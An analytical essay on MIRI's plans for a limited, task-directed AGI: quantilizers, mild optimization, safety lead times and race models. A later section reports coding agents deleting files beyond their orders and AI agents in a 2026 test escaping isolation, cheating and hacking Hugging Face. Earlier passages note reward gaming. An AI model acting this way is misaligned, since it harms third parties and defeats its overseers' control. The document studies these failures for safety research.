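Even a successful act might not bring a long stable period. If somebody destroyed the world's GPUs, developers could do much of the same work on ordinary processors, or design new chips that the machines failed to recognise. Yudkowsky made a similar point when a reader suggested destroying the world's chip factories. A generation later, he replied, people would have rebuilt them or found better algorithms that let old hardware run AGI. He said that melting GPUs would count as pivotal if the machines also prevented anyone from building new clusters, which would suspend AGI development indefinitely. MIRI had hoped that a few technical tasks would be enough, but a project that suspended development this way would have to keep enforcing the ban, and critics pointed out that it would then be acting much like a world government.

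A government might also seize the AGI and arrest its makers as soon as they acted. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not see how a project could realistically get into a position to carry out a pivotal act "in anything like the current world", even if it had solved alignment, though he thought this political problem looked much less impossible than alignment. This is a serious gap in step 4, because a technology can't end the acute risk period if nobody is in a position to use it.

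Some of the time pressure could come from inside the project. Even after stopping every rival, its leaders might feel they had to build a Sovereign soon, perhaps because they doubted they could control their limited AGI for long. They would then have to choose the Sovereign's goals in the hurry MIRI wanted to avoid.

One reply is that, by definition, an act is pivotal only if it gains plenty of time. But Yudkowsky counted his example of the uploaded researchers as pivotal, even though it does nothing by itself to delay other projects. The definition also doesn't help a project that has to judge beforehand whether its act will work.

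How long a delay has to last depends on what people can do with it. Six months would be very little time for ordinary researchers, but it would give each of the fifty uploaded researchers 5,000 years. A six-year delay could be pivotal if people already had a plan that needed only five years. Without such a plan, the delay would have to last until they solved alignment. Most of Yudkowsky's examples were meant to provide that kind of delay.

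## Why limit the system to set tasks and the least capability?

An AGI strong enough for a pivotal act would be dangerous even to its makers. MIRI hoped to reduce the danger by restricting both what the system would try to do and what it could do.

### Orders instead of a mission

Bostrom calls a task-directed AGI a "genie" and a self-directed one a "Sovereign". A genie could be told to build a machine that scans human brains, a task it can finish with a bounded amount of effort and resources, whereas a Sovereign could work forever on a goal like making humanity's future go well.

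Yudkowsky thought a genie might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a task, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its makers can limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A task also ends, after which the system has no reason to keep acting. And the makers have less to describe. It would be hard to tell a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other harm, but describing everything people value would probably be harder.

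He thought this might only reduce the alignment problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also advised researchers to think about Sovereigns first, list everything that could go wrong, and then check which of those problems a genie avoids. He feared that people who started with genies would overlook problems that genies have too.

He admitted that the users of a genie would be tempted to use it selfishly. The builders of a Sovereign have special power over other people mainly while they are building it, because afterwards it acts on goals they have already set. A genie's users can keep giving it new orders, any of which could be selfish, so the temptation lasts as long as they use it. Better alignment doesn't remove the temptation, since a perfectly obedient genie would carry out selfish orders too.

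A task limits how much an AGI tries to achieve, but the AGI may still work alone for a long time and make thousands of decisions without asking anyone. The word "task" can wrongly suggest a machine that waits for approval at every step. A commenter on *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, said that people naturally make this mistake and that he had made it himself.

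### Why a small goal is not enough

Most of the work is in getting the AGI to do only the task, which Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AGI should not paint everything else pink too, in case some of it counts as a car. It should not use poisonous paint to save money, run over people who stand in the way, or build small machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. If somebody presses the stop button, any machines it has built have to stop too.

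A modest goal isn't enough to make a system do just its task and then stop. Suppose that Mickey gives Soares's enchanted broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. This goal covers one cauldron and one morning, and the broom can't score higher than 1. But the broom maximizes its *expected* score, and it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory might be faulty. One more bucket always raises the expected score a little, and the flood doesn't lower it, so the broom keeps pouring.

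Arbital's remedy is to change the rule for choosing plans. The broom could accept any plan that has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, carry it out and stop. Economists call this "satisficing", or settling for good enough. But a plan that floods the whole workshop also meets that threshold, so the rule permits the flood without requiring it. The rule also permits the broom to build a second machine that maximizes without limit, since that would fill the cauldron too. Every part of the system needs the same restraint, because a component that tries to save as much computer memory as possible has an unlimited goal even if the broom as a whole doesn't.

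Another approach is to have the AGI avoid large effects of any kind, in the hope that "big" is easier to define than "bad". But an AGI that tried as hard as possible to change nothing might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars. Yudkowsky therefore wanted "mild optimization", in which the AGI does the job reasonably well with reasonably small side effects, then stops trying to improve either. In 2017 nobody had a definition of this that would work for a very capable system.

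One critic of Arbital's list thought that researchers were attacking these problems in the wrong order. He argued that people would reject a plan with huge side effects if they saw it, so an AI could learn from their judgments to avoid such plans, and researchers could focus on whatever learning fails to handle. He also said that hand-written rules had usually done worse than learning in the history of AI. Yudkowsky's side worried that learned caution might look perfect on small tests and fail on the one task that mattered. In the same discussion, somebody recalled an experiment in which the roboticist Chelsea Finn and her team taught a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where on camera it appeared to be inside. The team fixed this by giving the robot data on the position of its joints.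 The experiment partly supports both sides, since the robot learned the wrong lesson and a simple correction fixed it, but only after people had seen the failure.

### The plan that needs the least dangerous thinking

In October 2017 Yudkowsky applied this caution to the AGI's thinking as well as its orders. His minimality principle was to choose the least dangerous plan that would do the job. He judged a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AGI, and this danger can be very different from how risky the plan's physical steps look.

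By Yudkowsky's standard, for example, designing microscopic machines may be a safer task for an AGI than persuading the world's governments to ban dangerous AI, even though persuasion produces only words and looks less dangerous. To persuade governments, the AGI has to understand human minds in detail and search for ways to change them, and it could use the same skill on its operators. It could perhaps design the machines while knowing a great deal about molecules and very little about people. The same reasoning led Yudkowsky to prefer nanotechnology to AI-written alignment research.

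The principle also applies to how the AGI searches for solutions. Yudkowsky considered it dangerous for an AGI to search every possible field for ways to reach a goal. If an AGI that needs a stronger alloy searches only metallurgy, the worst result is probably a bad alloy. If it searches everything it knows, it may find that the easiest solution is to deceive a laboratory or tamper with the test equipment. Some problems do need broad searches, so he suggested that routine work should stay within one field and that broad searches should be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission. The operators would check the results before the AGI acted on them.

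Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the idea as "don't run the search". Developers would build an AGI that never looks for ways to escape, rather than let it look and count on it to reject them or on a barrier to stop it. Such an AGI is more likely to fail safely, as Bensinger wanted, if it turns out much smarter than its developers intended.

Limiting an AGI's abilities is difficult because general intelligence may not come in separate pieces. An AGI has no separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its developers can't simply make one strong and the other weak. They would have to know how its abilities actually divide before they could remove any, which is part of what MIRI meant by white-boxed understanding. They would also have to keep the system limited even though more knowledge and resources help with almost any task. The minimality principle is a goal for developers,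 but it doesn't include a method for restricting an ability they don't understand.

### A limit with a number attached

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, formalized one kind of limit in 2015. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from a group of high-scoring actions, whereas a maximizer picks the one with the highest score. It starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions and their probabilities, which might describe what a competent person would do. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative likelihoods. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

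The point of drawing at random is that a rare, disastrous action stays fairly rare. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but the top fraction q of the probability makes the surviving actions at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the goal leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

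expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The bound holds for every possible way of assigning harms to actions, so nobody has to know what the harms are. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better on average at the stated goal.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, used the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose human traders might adopt any of a million plans, all equally likely. The most profitable plan crashes the market and costs everyone else $10 billion, and the others are harmless. The expected cost of choosing at random is then $10,000. A maximizer always chooses the crash, which costs $10 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so its chance of causing the crash is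 1 in 10,000 and its expected cost is $1 million. That is 100 times the cost of choosing at random, the most the bound allows, but 10,000 times less than the maximizer's. In return, the owner gets a plan more profitable than 99% of the traders' plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer account of MIRI's research problems, compares the method to taking an apple from a big heap that contains one rotten apple. It points out that the chooser needn't be able to tell which apples are good. But somebody has to estimate how many are rotten and decide how much risk to accept, and the paper leaves open how to do either.

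The bound has a more serious weakness for MIRI's purposes, because people hardly ever manage a pivotal act. If one plan in a billion from the base distribution would end the acute risk period, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing it. Lowering q to one in a billion could make success likely, but it would also let the expected harm reach a billion times that of the base distribution. The project would then need a base distribution in which world-destroying plans are much rarer than world-saving ones, and it has no obvious way to check that. Quantilizers look much more useful for jobs that skilled people already do fairly well.

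Repeated choices cause a separate problem, because harm may come from their combination. If q = 0.1 and the harms of separate choices add up, total expected harm is still at most 10 times the base level. But a quantilizer that makes ten choices one after another can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. For example, a trading AI might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and later runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless, but a million of them could encode a dangerous AI. The owners could avoid the problem by quantilizing the whole sequence as one choice, but then they would have to rank an enormous number of sequences.

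Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the stated goal tends to overestimate how well an action turns out. If the effects left out of the goal can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary human behaviour may have great hidden benefits that make up for its hidden harms, and a quantilizer could lose the benefits while multiplying the harms. The blog post *when to use quantilization* concludes that this second case is the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous task, and that nobody yet knows whether any pivotal task fits the first case.

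Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, the program had to drive a car to a finish line but earned its reward for moving to the right. In another, it had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. In the third, it played pinball and could inflate its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary maximizers exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with simple imitation of human players, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered any guarantee. Carey's programs had to learn from a limited number of human games and could only approximate a true quantilizer, so the results reflect the difficulty of building one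 as much as the merits of the idea.

Developers of language models use a looser version of the same idea. They train a model to predict human text, then reward it for useful answers while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. The original model is unsure how that person would behave in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to bad behaviour there. The agent can get into such situations and exploit the uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues thought that models of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a small amount of further training gave some evidence that the theory was relevant in practice. A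 quantilizer would have a related problem if its base distribution came from the same sort of predictor.

A more recent theorem supports MIRI's general preference for weaker systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of what people want. Unless people specify the measure in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. But however little detail they can give, some measure would let a sufficiently restricted agent improve on what people achieve now. The theorem doesn't show how to find that measure, or whether an agent this restricted could still stop anyone from destroying the world.

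### Strawberries or human values?

A quantilizer limits how hard an AGI pursues a goal, but people still have to specify the goal and what the AGI should leave alone. Soares had used putting a strawberry on a plate as his example of a simple order that nobody could safely give. MIRI staff also used a harder version, in which the AGI has to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level and put them on a particular plate. The AGI would need powerful new technology to do this, but hardly any knowledge of ethics. Bensinger thought the task was similar in kind and difficulty to what an AGI would have to do to end the acute risk period.

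A much more ambitious target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AGI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. MIRI expected humanity to build something like this later, during the stable period. When Yudkowsky's memo came out in 2022, several readers questioned this order.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, suspected that the strawberry might be the harder target. She argued that a given agent's goals are a natural concept and probably have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "no undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity in the word "undesirable". Yudkowsky answered that if humans had a well-defined set of goals and somebody knew what they were, nobody would need CEV. Developers would instead have to train the AGI on ordinary situations, while it was still weak enough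 to be safe, and hope that it learned what people would want in very strange ones. They could not check the result by asking people, because a dangerous AGI could fool those people or take them apart.

Kosoy proposed getting around this by having the AGI treat the people who existed before it was switched on as programs running in the physical world, and work out what goals those programs had. Manipulating or killing people afterwards would not change the answer. She admitted that it is hard to define which programs are running and which of them count as agents, though she thought her own theory could do so with some caveats.

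Bensinger then conceded that CEV might be the easier problem in the abstract, but he expected developers to have between a few months and a few years after they learned to build AGI before somebody destroyed the world with it. He thought limits might work on that schedule but did not believe CEV could. Kosoy thought researchers could work out most of the theory in simplified settings before anyone built AGI, and then carry the answer over. So they disagreed less about which concept is simpler than about how much theory people can finish in advance. By 2022 Yudkowsky expected developers to fail even at the strawberry task, and he saw no room for what he called "luxury targets like CEV".

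Another commenter argued that limits already presuppose values, because an AGI must know which changes people care about to have a small impact, and whose correction counts to accept correction. The commenter concluded that researchers may as well work on values directly. Bensinger replied that developers might control what the AGI thinks about instead of what it wants. If it thought only about a few cubic feet of space, or only about objects smaller than 10 micrometres, it would have no reason to think about human beings. The commenter objected that a machine built without regard for the outside world could still harm it, for example by giving off a destructive amount of heat.

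Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening with an extremely intelligent AGI. He had in mind one only slightly beyond human ability, perhaps working in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people watching for dangerous waste. People can prepare for waste heat, whereas an AGI that thinks about its surroundings can plan ways around their precautions. This is a good answer to the heat problem, but it relies on directing what an AGI thinks about, and Bensinger said he did not know what research would make that possible.

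The commenter is right that a safe genie needs some human values, but it probably needs far fewer than a Sovereign does. An AGI that makes strawberries has to avoid poisoning people, but it doesn't have to know what sort of society they should live in a million years from now. A small mistake may also do less harm. Bensinger feared that a rushed, 95% correct version of CEV would be much more likely to cause suffering on an astronomical scale than a 95% correct strawberry-maker. The reply was that this depends on the kind of mistake. If an AGI's estimate of human values were off by 5% everywhere, the future would still be fairly good. If the estimate were wildly wrong in 5% of situations, the AGI might seek out those situations because it overrated them.

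### Many services instead of one agent

Both camps assumed that somebody would build a general agent and then have to direct it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could come to perform essentially every useful task as a large collection of separate services, without any single system that has its own goals.

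His argument starts from how people develop AI. Researchers design a system, train it for a purpose, test it and release it. AI can automate more and more of that work, so it can speed up AI development without any individual machine rewriting itself. One of the services would be creating new services. Together, the services would be as flexible as a general intelligence, because they could produce a specialized system for any new task. People would still choose the tasks.

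Translation was one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system might know a vast amount about the world and surpass every human translator, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler therefore separated broad knowledge from broad goals, whereas MIRI tended to treat broad ability as dangerous in itself. He made a similar argument about engineering. Designing a complicated machine involves smaller jobs, such as proposing parts, simulating them, criticising the proposals and comparing costs. Different systems can do these jobs and check one another, and he thought developers could easily disrupt any collusion among them. If services can provide all this, people have no pressing need for a general agent.

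This would make the minimal AGI unnecessary, but the danger that the AGI was supposed to end would remain. Drexler acknowledged that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen malicious users and produce addictive products. He also wrote that more research was needed on how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. In his scenario, careful developers have no reason to build an AGI agent, but careless ones can build one more easily than before. He hoped that the world would have powerful services to defend itself with, which makes his view closer to Christiano's many small steps than to a single pivotal act.

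### Agents that go beyond their orders

Developers in 2025 and 2026 followed neither plan closely. They trained broadly capable models and sold them as agents that can edit files, run programs and use the internet. People usually give these agents bounded tasks, as both Drexler and MIRI had wanted, but nobody has limited the models to the abilities those tasks need. The same model can write software, search for security flaws and discuss human psychology.

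In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents do more than the user authorised. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a working system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. In a set of paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when they didn't.

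The results support one of Yudkowsky's reasons for preferring genies. OpenHands, a product that asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. The same Claude model overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. Asking first therefore seems to help a lot, although the products also differ in other ways. Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would tempt an overeager agent, so the percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

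A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, set up an unauthorised message board to share what they had learned, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to do this, and they were mainly looking for the answers to their test problems.

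Each problem was a task in something close to MIRI's sense, since the agent had to exploit a flaw in one piece of software, retrieve a secret code and stop. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The earliest related activity, which did not involve hacking, began in May with a spreadsheet task, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The task referred to online files that the agent could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and the agent kept looking for a way to do it. A genie's ability to ask questions is of little use if nobody is there to answer and it has not learned that "I can't do this" is an acceptable result.

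Most of the agents in the July tests found the right code by cheating, and many then kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the test might also check *how* they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check. This is close to the broom that keeps pouring because the cauldron might not be full. The agents had already reached a finite goal and did further damage to remove a remaining doubt. One of them noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", so the problem was not simply a failure to understand the limits of its task.

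OpenAI had not designed these models to be fully task-directed. It had trained them with rewards for solving problems, and it found that attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The incident is therefore strong evidence that giving a general agent a bounded order does not make its behaviour bounded, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent built for mild optimization would have stopped. No developer has yet built such an agent at that level of ability.

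## How much lead time was thought necessary, and why?

A careful project needs extra time to design, build and test an AGI's limits, work that a reckless rival can skip. This extra time is the alignment cost. The project can take this time without being overtaken only if its safety lead time, meaning its head start over less careful rivals, is at least as long. MIRI asked in its fundraising post for a lead that would leave "a substantial amount of time" for safety measures, but gave no number. Yudkowsky gave numbers in February 2017 and again in his November memo.

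### Half as long again, or two years

In February, Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing power. The responsible one hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and it builds an aligned advanced AI. The reckless one cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on its abilities. He proposed that the responsible project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is the calendar time a project takes to work through its steps. Hiring more people may not shorten it much, because some steps have to wait for others.

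If the reckless project takes T years, the careful one therefore needs at least this much longer:

min(0.5T, 2 years)

| Reckless project (T) | Extra time, at least | Careful project, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 12 years |

For a ten-year project, 50% would be five years, so the two-year limit applies and the careful project needs only 20% longer. For projects of more than four years, the percentage of extra time needed falls as the project gets longer.

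If both projects work at the speeds in the table, the careful one finishes first only if its head start is longer than the extra time it spends on alignment. For example, if the reckless version takes four years and the rival starts a year and a half late, the rival finishes after five and a half years, six months before the careful project.

These figures are minimums. A project could meet Yudkowsky's standard and still have almost a 75% chance of failing. He didn't estimate how much longer a project would need for a 90% chance of success.

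### Rockets, secure software and reactors

Yudkowsky thought that any strong demand for safety or reliability would normally make a project take 50% longer. Engineers check a space probe unusually thoroughly because they can't repair it after launch. He believed that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. For some projects, NASA has written almost entirely bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, with several reviews and careful approval of every part. To make the OpenBSD operating system secure, its developers had to keep its code smaller than that of large Linux projects and approve each piece. He also thought that even without regulators, a nuclear power station that usually doesn't melt down would be harder to build than a coal-fired one.

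He then listed things that might slow down a careful AGI project in particular:

- Its programmers have to write abilities that a reckless project could get by letting its AGI improve itself.
- They have to build tools for watching how the AGI thinks. These might include a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first one.
- They can't use an enormous neural network in any part of the system that they need to understand and trust.
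- They have to rework every new method of improving performance so that it respects the AGI's limits.
- They can't rent computers from Amazon, because they don't trust Amazon with the code and don't want the AGI so close to the internet.
- People have to approve the AGI's major actions, so it can act no faster than they can decide.
- Before using it, some of the programmers ask it at length what it expects to happen, while others slow it down to examine its thoughts.
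- When something strange happens, they stop and find out why, where a reckless project would try different patches until the system seemed to run.

Yudkowsky expected anybody with a concrete plan for aligning an AI to have a list like this, though not necessarily this one. He expected one important idea on it to need several times as much work as planned. The builders would also have to strengthen parts that turned out not to need it, because they couldn't tell beforehand which part would fail. His example was the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*.

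He suspected that his doubters were thinking of AGI as a futuristic scenario and had forgotten what software projects are like. He recalled an experiment in which students' average-case predictions were indistinguishable from their best-case predictions, and the actual outcomes were usually a little worse than their worst-case predictions. Researchers had once made the same kind of mistake when they assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He wrote that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% more time in practice.

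These comparisons make it plausible that a careful project would take longer, but they are weaker evidence for how much longer. Many of them concern money or labour rather than time. NASA's code cost 100 times more per line, but it didn't necessarily take 100 times longer, because several people can review different parts at once. Yudkowsky measured none of these delays, and for OpenBSD he was guessing. He also chose fields in which safety takes a lot of work. An electrical fuse adds very little to the time it takes to design a kettle, but it protects against a single fault that engineers understand well and can cause as often as they like in a test. MIRI didn't expect AGI developers to understand their systems' faults that well or to be able to test them that freely.

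The comparisons could also understate the extra time that safety work would take. Reactor engineers know the physics of a meltdown, while nobody in 2017 knew how to align an AGI. A project missing an essential idea might wait much longer than two years for it. A rocket that explodes is also useless, so even a careless company has to pay for most of the work that prevents explosions. An unaligned AGI might seem to work well until it was too late, so a careless developer could skip all the safety work.

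The 50% figure is a reasonable working assumption for a large and very new piece of software. Yudkowsky gave no separate argument for the two-year limit, which seems meant to keep the claim modest for long projects.

### One year, two years or three months

In the November memo, Yudkowsky wrote that a good project needs enough resources to lead less cautious competitors by over a year. Later in the memo, he graded different levels of resources and rated a one-year lead over the general field only "improving". For an "adequate" grade, a project needed a two-year lead over everyone, and it had to be unclear whether rivals could catch up even if they tried.

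He also expected a dangerous period of at least a year when the project's AGI could destroy the world, but nobody could yet align it well enough to use it for a pivotal act. Anyone who got hold of the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and kill everyone, which is why he cared so much about secrecy.

In early September 2021 he gave another range in an online chat with anonymous invited participants. He said that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later".

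| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 50% or two years, whichever is less | Minimum extra time that a careful project needs |
| November 2017 | Over one year | Lead that Yudkowsky included among the requirements |
| November 2017 | Two years | Lead that he graded "adequate" |
| November 2017 | At least one year | Time in which an AGI can destroy the world but can't yet help save it |
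| September 2021 | Three months to two years | Time before another group builds an AGI that kills everyone |

The figures from 2017 are consistent if a project's total delay includes the dangerous year. Suppose again that a reckless project would take four years. A careful project might take five years to reach a dangerous AGI, because its methods are slower, and then another year to make that AGI safe to use. Alignment would then add two years, one before the dangerous period and one during it. A lead of just over a year would cover the dangerous period but not the earlier delay. It would cover both only if the reckless project were as short as about two years.

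Yudkowsky thought alignment would add at least two years to any project whose reckless version would take four years or more. The "adequate" two-year lead would therefore be just enough, and only if alignment took the least time he thought plausible. A leak would also shorten the lead. He estimated that rivals who learned a careful project's key ideas could build an unalignable AGI with 10% of the labour, and in less time.

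The range from 2021 is the time a project would have, whereas the February figure is the time it would need. Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first and somebody else to follow about a year later, unless spies stole the code sooner. If the second group was Anthropic, he thought it might hold back too. But he expected that after about two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, intelligence agencies and hobbyists, and one of them would run it without limits. His three-month estimate was for a worse case, in which developers kept publishing until AGI was obviously close, so others would already have almost everything they needed.

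Nearly all of this range is too short for a project that needs at least two extra years. But Yudkowsky's estimate of how quickly rivals would follow had changed little since 2017, when he treated a two-year lead as a serious goal. He had instead become much more pessimistic about alignment itself. When a participant asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he said technical, and he thought even a project with two clear years would need a "miracle".

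### Bostrom at Asilomar

MIRI's fundraising post supported its claim that a careful project needs a large lead by referring readers to a discussion at a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held the conference. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), Bostrom gave a talk on the afternoon of 7 January and then joined a panel with Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and others. Soares sat on another panel that afternoon. The programme lists video recordings of the talk and both panels.

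On the panel, Bostrom said that the speed of AI progress is hard to change because large forces are pushing on it. He thought it might be easier to make sure that whoever gets there first has enough of a lead to "slow down for a few months" during the transition. His remarks appear in an unofficial transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. The transcript is full of spelling mistakes but is probably accurate in substance, since its version of a remark by Hassabis about a "harmful race to the finish" closely matches a quotation on slides by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

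In the slides for his talk *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) considered how openness affects the lead. He suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of the nearest follower if developers shared little, and a few months ahead if they shared a lot, with question marks after both figures. With complete openness, the lead would be zero. Openness could stop a small group from keeping all the benefits of AI for itself, but he wrote "doom" beside the case in which safety needs significant extra work after the AI is complete.

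He wrote the same word beside another case, in which a safe AI at first performs much worse than an unsafe one. This case adds to Yudkowsky's argument because it shows that a careful project could finish first and still lose, if its AGI had to wait for people to approve each major action while a rival's AGI ran at full speed. The project's lead therefore has to last until the pivotal act is complete, not just until its AGI is ready.

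Bostrom's few months and Yudkowsky's two years differ partly because they cover different periods. Bostrom was talking about a slowdown at the very end, while Yudkowsky was counting all the extra time from the start of the project. Yudkowsky's closest equivalent to Bostrom's figure is the length of the dangerous period, which he expected to be at least a year, so they still disagreed.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

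In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), Bostrom had already helped to model mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

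The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, a skilled team can win without skipping precautions, but if it is small, all the teams are about equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions will probably win.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0, the teams don't care which of them succeeds, while at e = 1, each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

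If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its level of safety depends on the enmity and on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity

The second team can overtake the leader by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has a reason to race only if the leader's safety level, s, is higher than Δ/e.

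For example, suppose the lead, Δ, is 0.2. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Doubling the lead at maximum enmity would have the same effect. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety, which is roughly the position MIRI wanted for its careful project.

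Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk before anyone knows how capable each team will be. They plotted results for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. When μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
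| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity always increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases it too. The danger is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. A narrow lead pushes the leading team to cut corners on safety, but only if the team knows the lead is narrow.

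Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak if there are many teams. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A newer model described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy supports the usual pattern, in which more teams raise the risk. As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

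The model explains why a lead helps, but it can't be used to work out how many months are enough, because it measures leads in capability rather than time. It also leaves out two of MIRI's main worries. One is that a rival may not believe in the danger. Such a rival would take no precautions, and the leader could beat it only by keeping its own safety below Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The other worry is that even a project with a long lead may not know how to make an AGI safe, because nobody may know. In the model, any team can have complete safety if it accepts a low enough score, so a long enough lead always solves the problem.

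### Is safety work really extra work?

Even a reckless developer has to teach its AI to do roughly what people ask, because people have little use for an AI that ignores their instructions. Every developer may therefore have to do some of the careful project's safety work. If that work takes three years in total, and a rival must do two of those years' work to get a usable product, the careful project spends only one year more than the rival on safety. A participant in the 2021 chat argued similarly that a system would already need deep corrections to be useful on complex problems, and that its designers would probably notice serious faults while it was still fairly weak.

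Yudkowsky replied that corrections to a weak system may stop working when the system becomes much more capable. He imagined training a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain situations. If it then became far more intelligent without further training, he thought it would probably work out from the rules of arithmetic that the answer is 4. He expected a learned habit of not manipulating people to fail similarly, because the AGI's general skill at finding ways to reach its goals would be more deeply rooted than the habit.

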